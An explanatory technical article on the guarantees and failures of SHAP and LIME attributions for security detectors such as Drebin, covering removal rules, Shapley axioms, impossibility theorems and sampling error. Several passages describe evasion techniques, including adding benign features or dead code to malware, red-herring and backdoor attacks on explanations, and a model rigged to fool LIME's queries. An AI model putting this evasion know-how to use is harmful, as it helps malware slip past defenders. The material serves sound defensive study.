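# Shapley and LIME explanations of security classifiers: what they guarantee and where they fail under evasion attacks

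## Detectors, evasion attacks and explanations by feature removal

Security software increasingly uses classifiers trained on labelled examples to tell malicious files, network traffic and web pages from harmless ones. Such a classifier, or detector, returns a score, usually without a reason. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are two widely used methods for explaining the score afterwards. Both take one input, remove or alter some of its features, query the detector again and use the changes in score to compute an attribution, which gives each feature a number. The methods come from general machine learning, where usually nobody is trying to fool them. In security, an attacker who writes a malicious file chooses what the detector receives, and may choose it with the explanation in mind.

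### What a detector takes in

A program first turns a file or connection into a feature vector, and the detector maps that vector to a score. A standard research example is Drebin, an Android malware detector (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014). It scans an app without running it and collects eight sets of strings. Four come from the manifest, a file that declares the hardware and permissions the app requests, the names of its components and the system events it listens for. The other four come from the code and cover restricted system calls, the permissions the code really uses, suspicious calls and network addresses. Each of the about 545,000 distinct strings is a feature, with the value 1 if the app contains it and 0 if not. Training gives every feature a weight. The score is the sum of the weights of the features present, and Drebin labels the app malicious if the score exceeds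 a threshold. On 123,453 applications and 5,560 malware samples, Drebin caught 94% of the malware with false alarms on 1% of harmless apps.

In an example with invented numbers, an app requests permission to send text messages (weight 1.2), reads the phone's device ID (0.8) and contacts a certain host (0.4). Its other features have zero weight. The score of 2.4 exceeds the threshold of 1.0, so Drebin classifies the app as "malicious". To explain the verdict, Drebin selects the features with the largest weights towards "malicious" and uses them to fill in sentence templates such as "App uses suspicious API call".

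Network detectors mostly work on quantities. *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022) mentions packet lengths, protocol types and sequence numbers. (SoK, "systematization of knowledge", is the security field's label for a survey.) A detector that works on whole flows takes summaries instead, such as how long a connection lasted, how many bytes went each way, and how many connections the same source opened in the last few seconds. A phishing detector might take the length of a URL, the number of dots in it, and whether it has an IP address in place of the domain name.

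Many of these detectors are tree ensembles or neural networks, which have no single weight per feature. SHAP and LIME instead attribute the detector's score for a given file to individual features. The verdict also depends on a threshold the operator chooses, so two files that score just above and just below it can have almost the same attribution and opposite verdicts.

### Evasion, on paper and in a working file

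Evasion means altering a malicious input after training so that the detector scores it as benign. In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) treat evasion of Drebin as an optimisation problem in which the attacker seeks the lowest-scoring vector that differs from the original in at most a fixed number of features. They let the attacker add features but not remove them, because removal can easily break the malware. An extra permission doesn't affect how the app works, and extra code can be placed after a return instruction, where it never runs. In the invented example, the attacker adds three components that are common in harmless apps and have a weight of −0.6 each. The score falls from 2.4 to 0.6, and the detector now classifies the app as benign, although it still sends its text messages as before.

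So far only a vector has changed. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, separate this feature space from the problem space, which contains the real objects. A feature mapping φ leads from an object z to its vector x = φ(z). For software there is generally no way to run φ backwards, from the vector an attacker wants to an app that has it. The attacker has to transform the app and see which vector comes out, under four kinds of constraint:

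- **Available transformations:** what the attacker can do to the object at all, for instance add code but not delete it.
- **Preserved semantics:** the malware must still do its job. Equivalence of programs is undecidable in general, so in practice this means passing a set of tests.
- **Plausibility:** the result must look real to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** the change must survive ordinary clean-up. A tool that deletes unreachable code would undo the dead-code trick, as Melis and colleagues acknowledge.

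Meeting these constraints alters features the attacker did not intend to change. A new system call needs valid parameters and imported libraries, which may also be features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unintended changes side-effect features, η, so an attacker who aims for x + δ ends up at x + δ + η. Similarly, padding a network flow to hide a suspicious packet size also changes the byte count and average packet size.

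"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" proves that a feature-space attack is necessary but not sufficient for a problem-space attack. If no permitted change to the feature vector evades the detector, no modified app will, but a vector that does evade it may not correspond to any app that can be built. Experiments that only flip entries in a vector can therefore overstate the danger. Even so, the paper reports evading both Drebin and a hardened version of it by transplanting slices of code from harmless apps into malware. The attack took minutes per app and assumed complete knowledge of the detector.

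### What analysts want from an attribution

In *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers and built a taxonomy from 75 of them. They distinguish three groups who use explanations: people who work with a detector's output, people who design detectors, and adversaries.

Attributions help an analyst with a queue of alerts quickly decide which ones deserve attention and where to look first. They also help the analyst check the verdict. Bhusal and colleagues give the example of a port scan, in which an intruder probes a machine for open services. Port scans typically produce many short connections with few successful logins, so an alert deserves trust if the attribution highlights those features. If it highlights something unrelated, the verdict may be right by luck.

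Designers use attributions to look for artefacts of the training data. Pierazzi and colleagues recall a detector of malicious PDFs for which the presence of font objects was critical. Fonts have nothing to do with malice, and an attacker can easily add one. An attribution that ranks such a feature high shows the designer what to fix, but would also show an attacker what to exploit.

We know less about how well these methods work for their intended users than the number of papers suggests. Nadeem and colleagues found that 58% of the studies aimed to assist users of a detector, but that only 14% of cases included a user study.

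### Explanation by removing features

SHAP and LIME are among 26 existing methods that *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed all simulate the removal of features. Three choices specify each method: how to remove features, which model behaviour to explain, and how to summarise the results. In their usual forms, SHAP and LIME both explain the model's prediction for one input, which leaves only the choices of removal and summary. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) uses the same two choices.

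Removal needs a convention because a detector cannot run on half a vector. Let S be a coalition, the set of features that keep their real values x_S. Something has to fill the other positions. Write f(x_S) for the average score when the fillers come from a distribution q:

f(x_S) = E_q [ f(x_S, fillers) ]

The three common removal rules differ only in q. The baseline rule replaces removed features with fixed values, such as zeros. The marginal rule draws the replacement values from the data, ignoring the features that were kept. The conditional rule draws them from the data given the features that were kept.

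We now remove the text-message permission from the earlier app with a score of 2.4. We assume that 30% of all apps request this permission, but 80% of apps that otherwise look like this one do.

| Removal rule | Value of the removed permission | f(x_S) | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (zero) | always 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Marginal | 1 in 30% of draws | 1.56 | 0.84 |
| Conditional | 1 in 80% of draws | 2.16 | 0.24 |

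Although the detector here is a plain sum and therefore transparent, the effect of one permission varies fivefold depending on the removal rule. Under the conditional rule, removing the permission has little effect because the app's other features already make its presence likely.

Researchers disagree about which rule is right. Covert and colleagues argue that only the conditional rule agrees with the standard axioms of probability. Lin and colleagues note that the baseline and marginal rules are common in practice because they are simple to estimate, while the conditional rule requires a harder and more error-prone estimate of how features depend on one another. But the simpler rules can involve running the detector on combinations of values that no real file has. Explanation tools also use different rules. In Covert and colleagues' classification, LIME uses default values for images and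 a replacement distribution for tables. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP for arbitrary models, uses the marginal rule, while TreeSHAP, the version for tree ensembles, uses a distribution taken from the trees themselves. Two products that both advertise "SHAP values" may therefore compute different quantities for the same alert.

The other choice is how to summarize the effects of removing features. The table uses the simplest summary, the fall in score when a single feature is removed. Because features interact, most methods combine scores from many of the 2^d possible coalitions of d features. The Shapley value averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which features can be added. LIME fits a small linear model to the detector's outputs and reports its coefficients.

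### Three questions behind the word "fidelity"

A faithful explanation may mean one of three things. The first is that the attribution describes what the detector computes at this input, which is fidelity proper. The second is that the attribution stays nearly the same when the input changes slightly. Bhusal and colleagues list this as a separate property, stability, and Lin and colleagues state it formally as a requirement that the distance between the attributions of x and x′ be controlled by the distance between x and x′. The third, which matters most after an attack, is that the attribution points to what the attacker changed.

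A removal-based attribution is computed from f(x_S), so it compares a file with versions of it that lack some features. It does not compare the file with the version that existed before the attacker edited it, which the analyst generally does not have.

The answers can differ widely, as the altered app shows. With zeros as the baseline, each feature's attribution equals its weight, so fidelity is perfect. The three original features keep their attributions of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. Whether the three additions show up depends on the display. Drebin as Arp and colleagues describe it lists the largest weights on the malicious side, so it never shows features with a weight of −0.6. Melis and colleagues describe a Drebin that reports the highest absolute weights, and a top-five list would include all three additions. An attacker who expects such a list can spread the same −1.8 over thirty additions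 of −0.06 each, which all rank below the host address, but this takes thirty changes to a working app instead of three.

Stable explanations are not always desirable. In *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, Noppel and Wressnegger point out that when a classifier's verdict changes from malicious to benign, the explanation has to be allowed to change too, because it now concerns a different verdict. A defender who hopes to detect evasion by monitoring attributions even needs them to change, which partly conflicts with an analyst's need for stable explanations.

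### Three threats, and who can carry them out

Noppel and Wressnegger sort attacks by what the attacker preserves and what the attacker alters. Two of their classes, applied to inputs, are the most relevant here, along with one threat to the detector itself.

| Threat | What the attacker alters | Verdict | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving attack | the input | stays | changes |
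| Explanation-preserving attack | the input | changes | looks as before |
| Detector built to deceive its explainer | the model, or the system around it | stays, on real inputs | hides what the model relies on |

A prediction-preserving attack changes the attribution a great deal while barely changing the score. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, treat this as the most common attack on explanations of single predictions, and much of the work on it concerns images. The detector still flags malware altered this way, so the malware's author gains little unless the misleading explanation persuades an analyst to dismiss the alert or search in the wrong place.

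An explanation-preserving attack changes a classifier's verdict but leaves the explanation intact. This suits malware badly, because the analyst would see a benign verdict alongside reasons to suspect the file. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) describes a variant that makes more sense, the red-herring attack, which turns the verdict benign and shows the analyst benign features as the reason. Noppel and Wressnegger class attacks that alter both verdict and explanation as dual attacks.

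Anyone who can submit a file or open a connection can attempt these attacks on the input. Success depends on how much the attacker knows about the detector and the explainer. It also depends on the problem-space constraints, which the input must satisfy while the attacker tries to control both the detector's output and the explanation.

An attacker who builds a deceptive detector, instead of evading an existing one, needs a model that agrees with an honest one on real inputs but receives different attributions. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, cites a construction by Slack and colleagues that uses the original model for real inputs and other models for the queries that LIME generates. Testing accuracy on real files would not expose it. Lin and colleagues prove that under the conditional removal rule, two models that agree on all realistic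 inputs get the same attributions. The baseline and marginal rules lack this guarantee.

A dishonest vendor, an insider or a platform to which a company outsources training could mount this attack. An ordinary malware author could not, except perhaps by planting samples in the training data. Noppel reports on a master's thesis in which the student tried to implant a backdoor that changes explanations through poisoned data alone. The attack worked in some settings, but the attacker had to control every training batch, and changing the graphics card or the order of the batches was enough to make it fail.

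## What the Shapley axioms fix and what they leave open

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1951 as a rule for dividing a payoff among people who earned it together. He described the situation with a function v, called the game, where v(S) is the amount that a coalition S of players could earn on its own. SHAP applies the same rule to one input of a detector. The features are the players, and v(S) is f(x_S), the detector's average score with only the features in S kept.

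### The formula on a toy detector

The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in score when i joins. It usually depends on which features are already there, so the Shapley value averages it over all the orders in which d features can arrive:

φ_i = Σ over S not containing i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The fraction is the share of the d! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. An exact calculation needs the scores of all 2^d coalitions, so practical tools use estimates.

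Take a detector with three yes-or-no features that flags a file when its score exceeds 0.5:

f(a, b, c) = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.1b + 0.5ab − 0.6abc

Features a and b are mildly suspicious alone and very suspicious together, while c is common in harmless files and offsets the combination. A file with a and b but without c, written (1,1,0), scores 0.9, so the detector flags it. Suppose removing a feature sets it to zero. Then v is 0.1 for the empty coalition, 0.3 for a alone, 0.2 for b alone and 0.9 for both. Feature c is already zero in this file, so adding it to any coalition leaves v unchanged.

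| Order of arrival | a adds | b adds |
|---|---|---|
| a before b | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| b before a | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The attributions are 0.45, 0.35 and 0. They sum to 0.8, which is the score of 0.9 minus the score of 0.1 with every feature removed.

These numbers are averages, and neither equals the effect of removing its feature from the file. Removing b lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, well under the threshold, but an analyst who subtracts b's 0.35 from 0.9 would expect a score of 0.55 and a verdict that stays malicious.

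### Four axioms and one rule

The case for this particular average rests on four axioms, which Merrick and Taly state in *The Explanation Game* (2019) roughly as follows:

- **Efficiency:** the attributions sum to v(all features) − v(no features).
- **Symmetry:** if i and j make the same contribution to every coalition that contains neither, they get equal attributions.
- **Null player (or dummy):** a feature that never changes v gets zero.
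- **Additivity:** the attributions for the sum of two games are the sums of the attributions for each. (Linearity extends this to games multiplied by a constant.)

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four axioms. Any game can be written in exactly one way as a sum of simple pieces, each worth a fixed amount w when every feature in some group T is present and zero otherwise. Within a piece, the features outside T are null players and get zero. The features in T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency makes each share w/|T|. By additivity, a feature's total share is the sum of its shares in the pieces, so the axioms allow only one allocation.

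The toy formula assigns 0.2 to a, 0.1 to b and 0.5 to the pair. Splitting the pair's 0.5 evenly gives a 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 and b 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35, the same values as before. According to *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026), other weightings of the marginal contributions keep linearity and the null-player property but in general lose efficiency and symmetry.

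None of these axioms addresses evasion. Each concerns a single game or compares games with the same players, and each input defines its own game. When an attacker edits a file, the edited file defines a new v, and the Shapley value still satisfies all four axioms exactly. Efficiency then guarantees that the attributions account for the new score, but it doesn't show whether that score is wrong.

### From games to models

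Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the uniqueness result to machine learning. They considered explanations of the form g(z′) = φ_0 + Σ φ_i z′_i, where z′_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if not, and showed that six existing methods, including LIME, have this form. They then required three properties. Local accuracy is another name for efficiency. Missingness requires that features absent from the input get zero attribution. Consistency requires that if a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition in one model as in another, its attribution must not be lower in the first model. They proved that only Shapley values have all three properties.

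The theorem is false as stated. It relies on a 1985 result by the game theorist H. Peyton Young, which also requires symmetry. Lundberg and Lee believed that symmetry followed from consistency. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample, a rule that always adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with the change in the model's output when it is added. This rule has all three properties, but its attributions can differ from Shapley values. If the model is the product of three features that all equal 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline, the rule gives all the credit to the last feature, while Shapley gives each a third.

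Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, repaired the theorem by restoring symmetry and applying both symmetry and consistency only to features that are present. He also found that the printed formula gives the wrong total when a feature is absent. Taken literally, it would produce attributions that sum to 0.48 on the toy file instead of 0.80. These problems do not affect the Shapley value itself, which is symmetric, but the three properties that Lundberg and Lee list do not uniquely determine it.

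Even the repaired theorem takes v as given, which is a larger gap. Lundberg and Lee define v by the conditional rule, as the expected score given the features in S. Because that expectation is hard to compute, they assume that the features are independent, which turns it into the marginal rule. Also assuming a linear model turns it into a baseline rule with average values as the baseline. On real data, where features depend on one another and detectors are not linear, these rules define three different games, each with its own Shapley values, and the axioms hold for all of them.

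### The removal rule changes the ranking

The toy file shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose that half of all files have trait a, half have b, and 40% have both, so that a file with one of them has the other with probability 0.8. Half of all files have c, independently of the rest. The Shapley values for the same file and the same detector are then:

| Removal rule | Score with all features removed | a | b | c | Sum |
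|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (zero) | 0.10 | 0.450 | 0.350 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Marginal | 0.33 | 0.215 | 0.165 | 0.190 | 0.57 |
| Conditional | 0.33 | 0.185 | 0.165 | 0.220 | 0.57 |

Feature c is irrelevant under the baseline rule but is the most important feature under the conditional rule, even though the file doesn't have it. It gets credit for being absent, because half of all files contain c and its presence would have lowered this file's score. An analyst who reads the first row looks for a and b, while one who reads the last row learns, correctly, that the file lacks something that would have made it look harmless. All three rows satisfy efficiency, symmetry, the null-player axiom and additivity, so the axioms don't determine which one to show.

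Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that this multiplicity leaves the uniqueness result "meaningless" as a justification. They instead state axioms about the model f rather than the game v, and prove that the baseline version is the only method that satisfies linearity, the dummy axiom, symmetry and two further conditions, along with minor technical ones. The first further condition is that a change of units, such as from seconds to milliseconds, must not affect any attribution. The second is that if the score never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature in the input must not lower its attribution. This theorem does single out one method for detectors, but someone still has to choose the baseline. Zeros are a natural choice for a binary vector of strings, but it is much less obvious what value a "removed" connection time should have.

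*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) also attempts to put axioms on the choice of the value function v. Its method, JBshap, takes both the model f and the data density p as inputs, and its attributions sum to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′) for a baseline x′. The attributions therefore no longer account for the score alone. Files unlike anything in the data, which are often the ones of interest in security, have a density near zero, so f(x)p(x) is also near zero even when the detector gives them a high maliciousness score.

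Practitioners have not settled on one value function either. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (February 2026) describes the marginal rule as dominant in recent work and notes that the most commonly used open-source SHAP packages apply it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (also February 2026) calls the conditional version standard. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, says the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice and backs an earlier recommendation that every paper name the one it computes. It would make sense for security products to name theirs too.

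### Credit for a feature the detector ignores

Under the conditional rule, a feature the detector doesn't use can get a nonzero Shapley value, even though the null-player axiom seems to rule this out. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple proof using the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and data in which x₂ always equals x₁, with 0 and 1 equally likely. In Android terms, x₁ could be the permission to send text messages and x₂ the code that sends them, if every app had both or neither. The detector reads only the permission.

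For an app with both features, the score is 1 and the average score is 0.5, so the Shapley values must sum to 0.5. If x₂ is added first, knowing it reveals x₁, and the expected score rises from 0.5 to 1. If x₂ is added second, the expected score doesn't change. The Shapley value of x₂ is the average of these two changes, 0.25, which is the same as the permission's. Under the marginal rule, adding x₂ doesn't change the expected score in either order, so its value is 0 and the permission's is 0.5.

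Janzing and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict the axiom, because the axiom concerns the game v, and v does change under the conditional rule when x₂ joins. But people who read the attribution care about f. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect on real data. Their example was a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of its ten features. The conditional rule gave non-zero attributions to the other seven, and the baseline rule gave them zero.

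They also describe a worse failure for continuous features. Suppose the conditional average uses only training examples that share the kept values, and no other example shares any value with the input. Keeping any single feature then leaves only the input in the average. The first feature added therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over all orders gives every feature the same amount, whatever the detector computes. Exact byte counts and durations of network flows can easily be unique in this way. Averaging over nearby examples helps, but the result then depends on how close an example must be to count.

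Researchers disagree about whether a feature the model ignores deserves credit. Kumar and colleagues, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), call this the debate over indirect influence. One side finds the credit useful because an ignored feature that predicts one the model uses also carries information about the score. Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical. Janzing and colleagues agree with them on causal grounds, arguing that the inputs cause the detector's output, so credit should reflect what happens when somebody sets a feature to a value and leaves the others alone. The marginal rule measures this, so they consider it the right definition, though Lundberg and Lee adopted it as a convenient approximation.

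This argument is compelling for a designer who wants to know which edits would change the score, since editing x₂ doesn't change it. But the conditional rule's fault follows from its main strength, Lin and colleagues' guarantee that models which agree on all realistic inputs get equal attributions. A detector that reads only x₁ and one that reads only x₂ agree on every realistic app, so the rule must give them the same attributions and cannot assign zero to the ignored feature in both. No removal rule can offer this guarantee and also show which of two perfectly matched features the detector reads. The marginal rule shows which one it reads by running the detector on apps that have one feature without the other, but such apps may not exist.

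### One explanation, many detectors

Suppose everyone agrees on the removal rule and computes the values exactly. It's still an open question how much the attributions reveal about the detector. Compare the toy detector with another one:

f₂(a, b, c) = 0.1 + 0.6a + 0.5b − 0.3ab

| | Score of (1,1,0) | Attribution of a | Attribution of b | Score without a | Score without b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
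| f | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| f₂ | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

With a zero baseline, f and f₂ get identical explanations for a file that has both traits, a and b. However, f classifies a file as malicious only if both traits are present, while f₂ requires only one. An attacker who deletes traits therefore has to remove one to evade f but both to evade f₂, and the attributions don't show this difference.

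The example is not unusual. Once v(∅) is fixed, a game on d features has 2^d − 1 free values, and the Shapley value reduces them to d numbers. For 20 features, it reduces 1,048,575 values to 20. In *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to linearity, which makes the Shapley value a linear map with a very large null space, the set of changes to a game that leave every attribution the same. They score a ranking by adding players from the top down and summing the game's value after each step. They prove that any game with three or more players can be changed so that a different set of rankings scores best while the Shapley values stay the same.

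They also give two four-player games, found instantly by random search, in which the Shapley ranking is the best possible for each game and the worst possible for their sum. Their alternative drops additivity and efficiency and uses the coefficients of the additive function that best approximates the game. Without additivity, a program can no longer explain each tree in an ensemble separately and add up the results. Any method that summarises a game in d numbers must discard most of the information in it, so a nonlinear method can only improve the choice of what is discarded.

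### Why complete and linear methods can fail to beat guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two detectors with the same explanation can differ in the very behaviour the user is asking about. In the paper's setting, the user asks how the score behaves as one feature x_j varies within a distance δ of its present value, for instance whether it rises or falls, or whether it changes at all. The user sees only the attributions and has to decide between two candidate behaviours.

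The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A complete method satisfies efficiency, so its attributions sum to f(x) minus the average score over a baseline distribution μ. A linear method, in their sense, treats a model that is a sum of one-feature functions one function at a time, so that each feature gets the attribution it would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. There are also two assumptions about the setting:

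- The feature can vary continuously around x_j, and μ puts some probability outside the interval the user asks about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

A hypothetical flow detector shows how the proof works. Its score depends only on how long a connection lasts. The score rises steadily between nine and eleven seconds and is 0.6 at ten. Half of the baseline flows are spread evenly over this range, so their average score is 0.6, and the rest last much longer or shorter. Because duration is the only relevant feature, completeness fixes its attribution for a ten-second connection at 0.6 minus the average baseline score. If the detector gives the distant flows a score of 0, the baseline average is 0.3 and the attribution is +0.3.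 If it gives them 0.6, the attribution is 0, and if it gives them 1, the attribution is −0.2. The detector behaves the same way near ten seconds in all three cases. If the score instead fell steadily between nine and eleven seconds, with the same average, all three attributions would be unchanged.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, the class contains a model that has both. They then consider a user's rule for deciding between two candidate behaviours. They measure it by its specificity and sensitivity, which are its chances of being right under each behaviour for the least favourable model. For every rule based on attributions alone, specificity is at most 1 − sensitivity, a bound that a coin flip reaches with 0.5 for each.

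So raising a feature with a positive attribution does not necessarily raise the score, and it is not always safe to ignore a feature with zero attribution. In the toy file, c has zero attribution under the zero baseline, but adding c would lower the score from 0.9 to 0.3.

This is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that attributions are more reliable on real detectors. First, for very simple models of the form f(x) = k·xⁿ − x, with k drawn from a normal distribution, a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope 25% to 50% of the time for a range of baselines. Second, they trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, computed attributions for 20 test inputs, and compared them with how the network behaved when a feature moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed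 close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

None of the eight datasets contains malware or network traffic, so the experiment shows what can happen but gives no error rate for security. The theorem applies to quantities such as durations and byte counts. Its proof needs room around x_j, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete features only if they take more than a few values, which leaves out Drebin's strings. The comparison of f and f₂ shows that binary features are ambiguous in a different way. The theorem also doesn't cover the conditional rule when features depend on one another, because the rule can then credit a feature the model ignores, and a method that does so is not linear in the required sense. Crediting ignored features is itself a failure, so this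 exemption is not a reason to prefer the conditional rule.

### Querying the detector directly

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to define the task first and then run the detector on the inputs that decide it. To find out whether the score reacts to a feature within a distance δ, sample n values in that range and look at the scores. If the score can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and a change of ε counts as a reaction, this test never raises a false alarm and detects a real reaction with probability

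1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bracket is 0.6, and five queries give a probability of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features and otherwise similar settings, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries.

The bound L is a real restriction in security because the score of a tree ensemble jumps at its thresholds. No such L exists for these models, so sampling can miss a narrow range of values with a very different score. Binary features are easier. Three queries are enough to learn which single changes reverse the verdict on the toy file. The score is 0.2 without a, 0.3 without b, and 0.3 with c added. All three changes to the feature vector reverse the verdict, which one would not guess from the attributions of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.

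A direct query can address only the specific question it was designed for, while an attribution gives an analyst something to examine before they have a question. This is a fair reason to keep attributions for a first look at an alert, but a poor reason to rely on them to predict what the detector would do with a slightly different file.

### Ranking features that carry the same information

A further impossibility result concerns detectors that somebody trains more than once. In May 2026 Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, that is, strongly correlated with one another. Their rankings are global. They order features by importance for a model as a whole, for example by average absolute SHAP value over many inputs, and do not explain a single alert. The three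 words have special meanings:

- **Faithful:** whenever a model gives feature j a higher importance than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair, with no ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness of Bilodeau and colleagues, which is efficiency.

The proof relies on the Rashomon property, which requires that for any two features in a correlated group, some possible model gives the first more importance and another gives the second more. A complete ranking must place one feature of the pair, say j, above the other, k. If the ranking is also stable, it places j above k for every model. But at least one of those models gives k more importance, so the ranking is not faithful for that model.

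Correlation makes the Rashomon property likely. If two features are interchangeable in the data, like the text-message permission and the matching code, then swapping these inputs in any detector that relies on the first gives an equally accurate detector that relies on the second. The random seed can determine which one a training run produces.

The theorem is close to a restatement of its condition, since if models rank features differently, no single ranking can agree with them all. How often models disagree is more informative. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and the order of two interchangeable features can flip in up to half of all retraining runs. Their formulas for the size of the effect are less dependable. For gradient-boosted trees, an ensemble in which each tree corrects the errors of the previous ones, the simplest formula predicts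 that at a correlation of 0.9 the leading feature gets 5.26 times as many splits as the other. They measured ratios between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

They also describe Bilodeau and colleagues as having proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That is a misreading, since SHAP has both.

They give up completeness with a procedure called DASH, which trains many models with different seeds, averages their SHAP importances and reports ties between features it cannot separate. They report that with 25 or more models, the order flips less than 1% of the time. This suits a researcher who wants to know which features matter for detecting a type of malware. It's less useful to an analyst with an alert from one deployed detector, which may rely on the permission alone even if the average over 25 detectors is a tie. The stability also covers only retraining on the same data,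 so it guarantees nothing about the attributions of a file that somebody has edited.

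## Estimating Shapley values from a limited number of queries

The axioms and impossibility results above concern exact Shapley values, which require too much computation for most detectors. Explanation tools estimate them from a limited number of queries, so the attributions an analyst sees also contain sampling error. There are good bounds on that error, but they assume that the tool actually draws its samples at random.

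### Why exact values need every coalition

Every coalition's score enters every feature's Shapley value, positively if the feature is in the coalition and negatively if it isn't. Skipping a coalition could therefore miss unusual detector behavior that affects the values. With 48 features there are about 281 trillion coalitions, and scoring them all for one file would take almost nine years at a million inputs per second. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) note in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* that exact computation is NP-hard in general, so a shortcut that works for every game is unlikely.

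Estimation is still feasible because most individual coalitions barely affect the result. In the Shapley value of feature i, the coalition that contains only i has a weight of 1/48, while each of the 32 trillion coalitions of 24 features has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁵. These larger coalitions affect the value only through their average, which a modest random sample estimates well.

The baseline rule can also reduce the number of players. A feature that already has its baseline value is a null player, so if removing a string means setting it to zero, an app with 60 of Drebin's 545,000 strings has only 60 players. Under the marginal rule, the other strings are players too, because some of the apps that supply replacement values contain them.

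### Averaging over random orders

Permutation sampling estimates the Shapley value directly from its definition as an average over orders:

1. Shuffle the features.
2. Query the detector with every feature removed.
3. Restore the features one at a time in the shuffled order, and credit each with the change in score.
4. Repeat with new shuffles and average each feature's credits.

Adding the d features one at a time in a random order takes d + 1 queries and gives a credit for every feature. Averaging each feature's credits over many such orders gives an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

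In the toy file with features a and b but not c, feature a contributes 0.2 in half of the orders and 0.7 in the rest. The average is 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so the typical error after 100 random orders is 0.025. Choosing the orders better can reduce this error. Mitchell and colleagues test antithetic sampling, which follows each order with its reverse. On the toy file, one such pair gives the exact values, 0.45 for a and 0.35 for b, as it does in any game where features interact only in pairs. Another method, kernel herding, picks each new order to differ from the earlier ones. Under certain conditions, its error is inversely proportional to the number of orders rather than to the square root of that number.

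Within one order, the credits always sum to the full score minus the score with all features removed. The estimates therefore satisfy efficiency exactly after a single order, even if they are inaccurate, so checking this sum won't reveal that a tool used too few samples.

### How many orders are enough

Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, derived bounds that hold for a finite number of orders. An earlier bound relied on the central limit theorem, which is only exact as the number of orders goes to infinity. If a feature's marginal contributions lie in an interval of width r, Hoeffding's inequality gives, for m random orders,

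P( |estimate − φ_i| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²/r²)

For a score between 0 and 1, a marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1, so r = 2. An error below 0.05 with 95% confidence then takes 2,952 orders for one feature. To cover all 48 features at once, allow each a failure probability of 0.05/48, so that the total is at most 0.05. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) uses this argument, known as a union bound. The number of orders becomes

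m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2d/δ) = 800 × ln(1,920) ≈ 6,050

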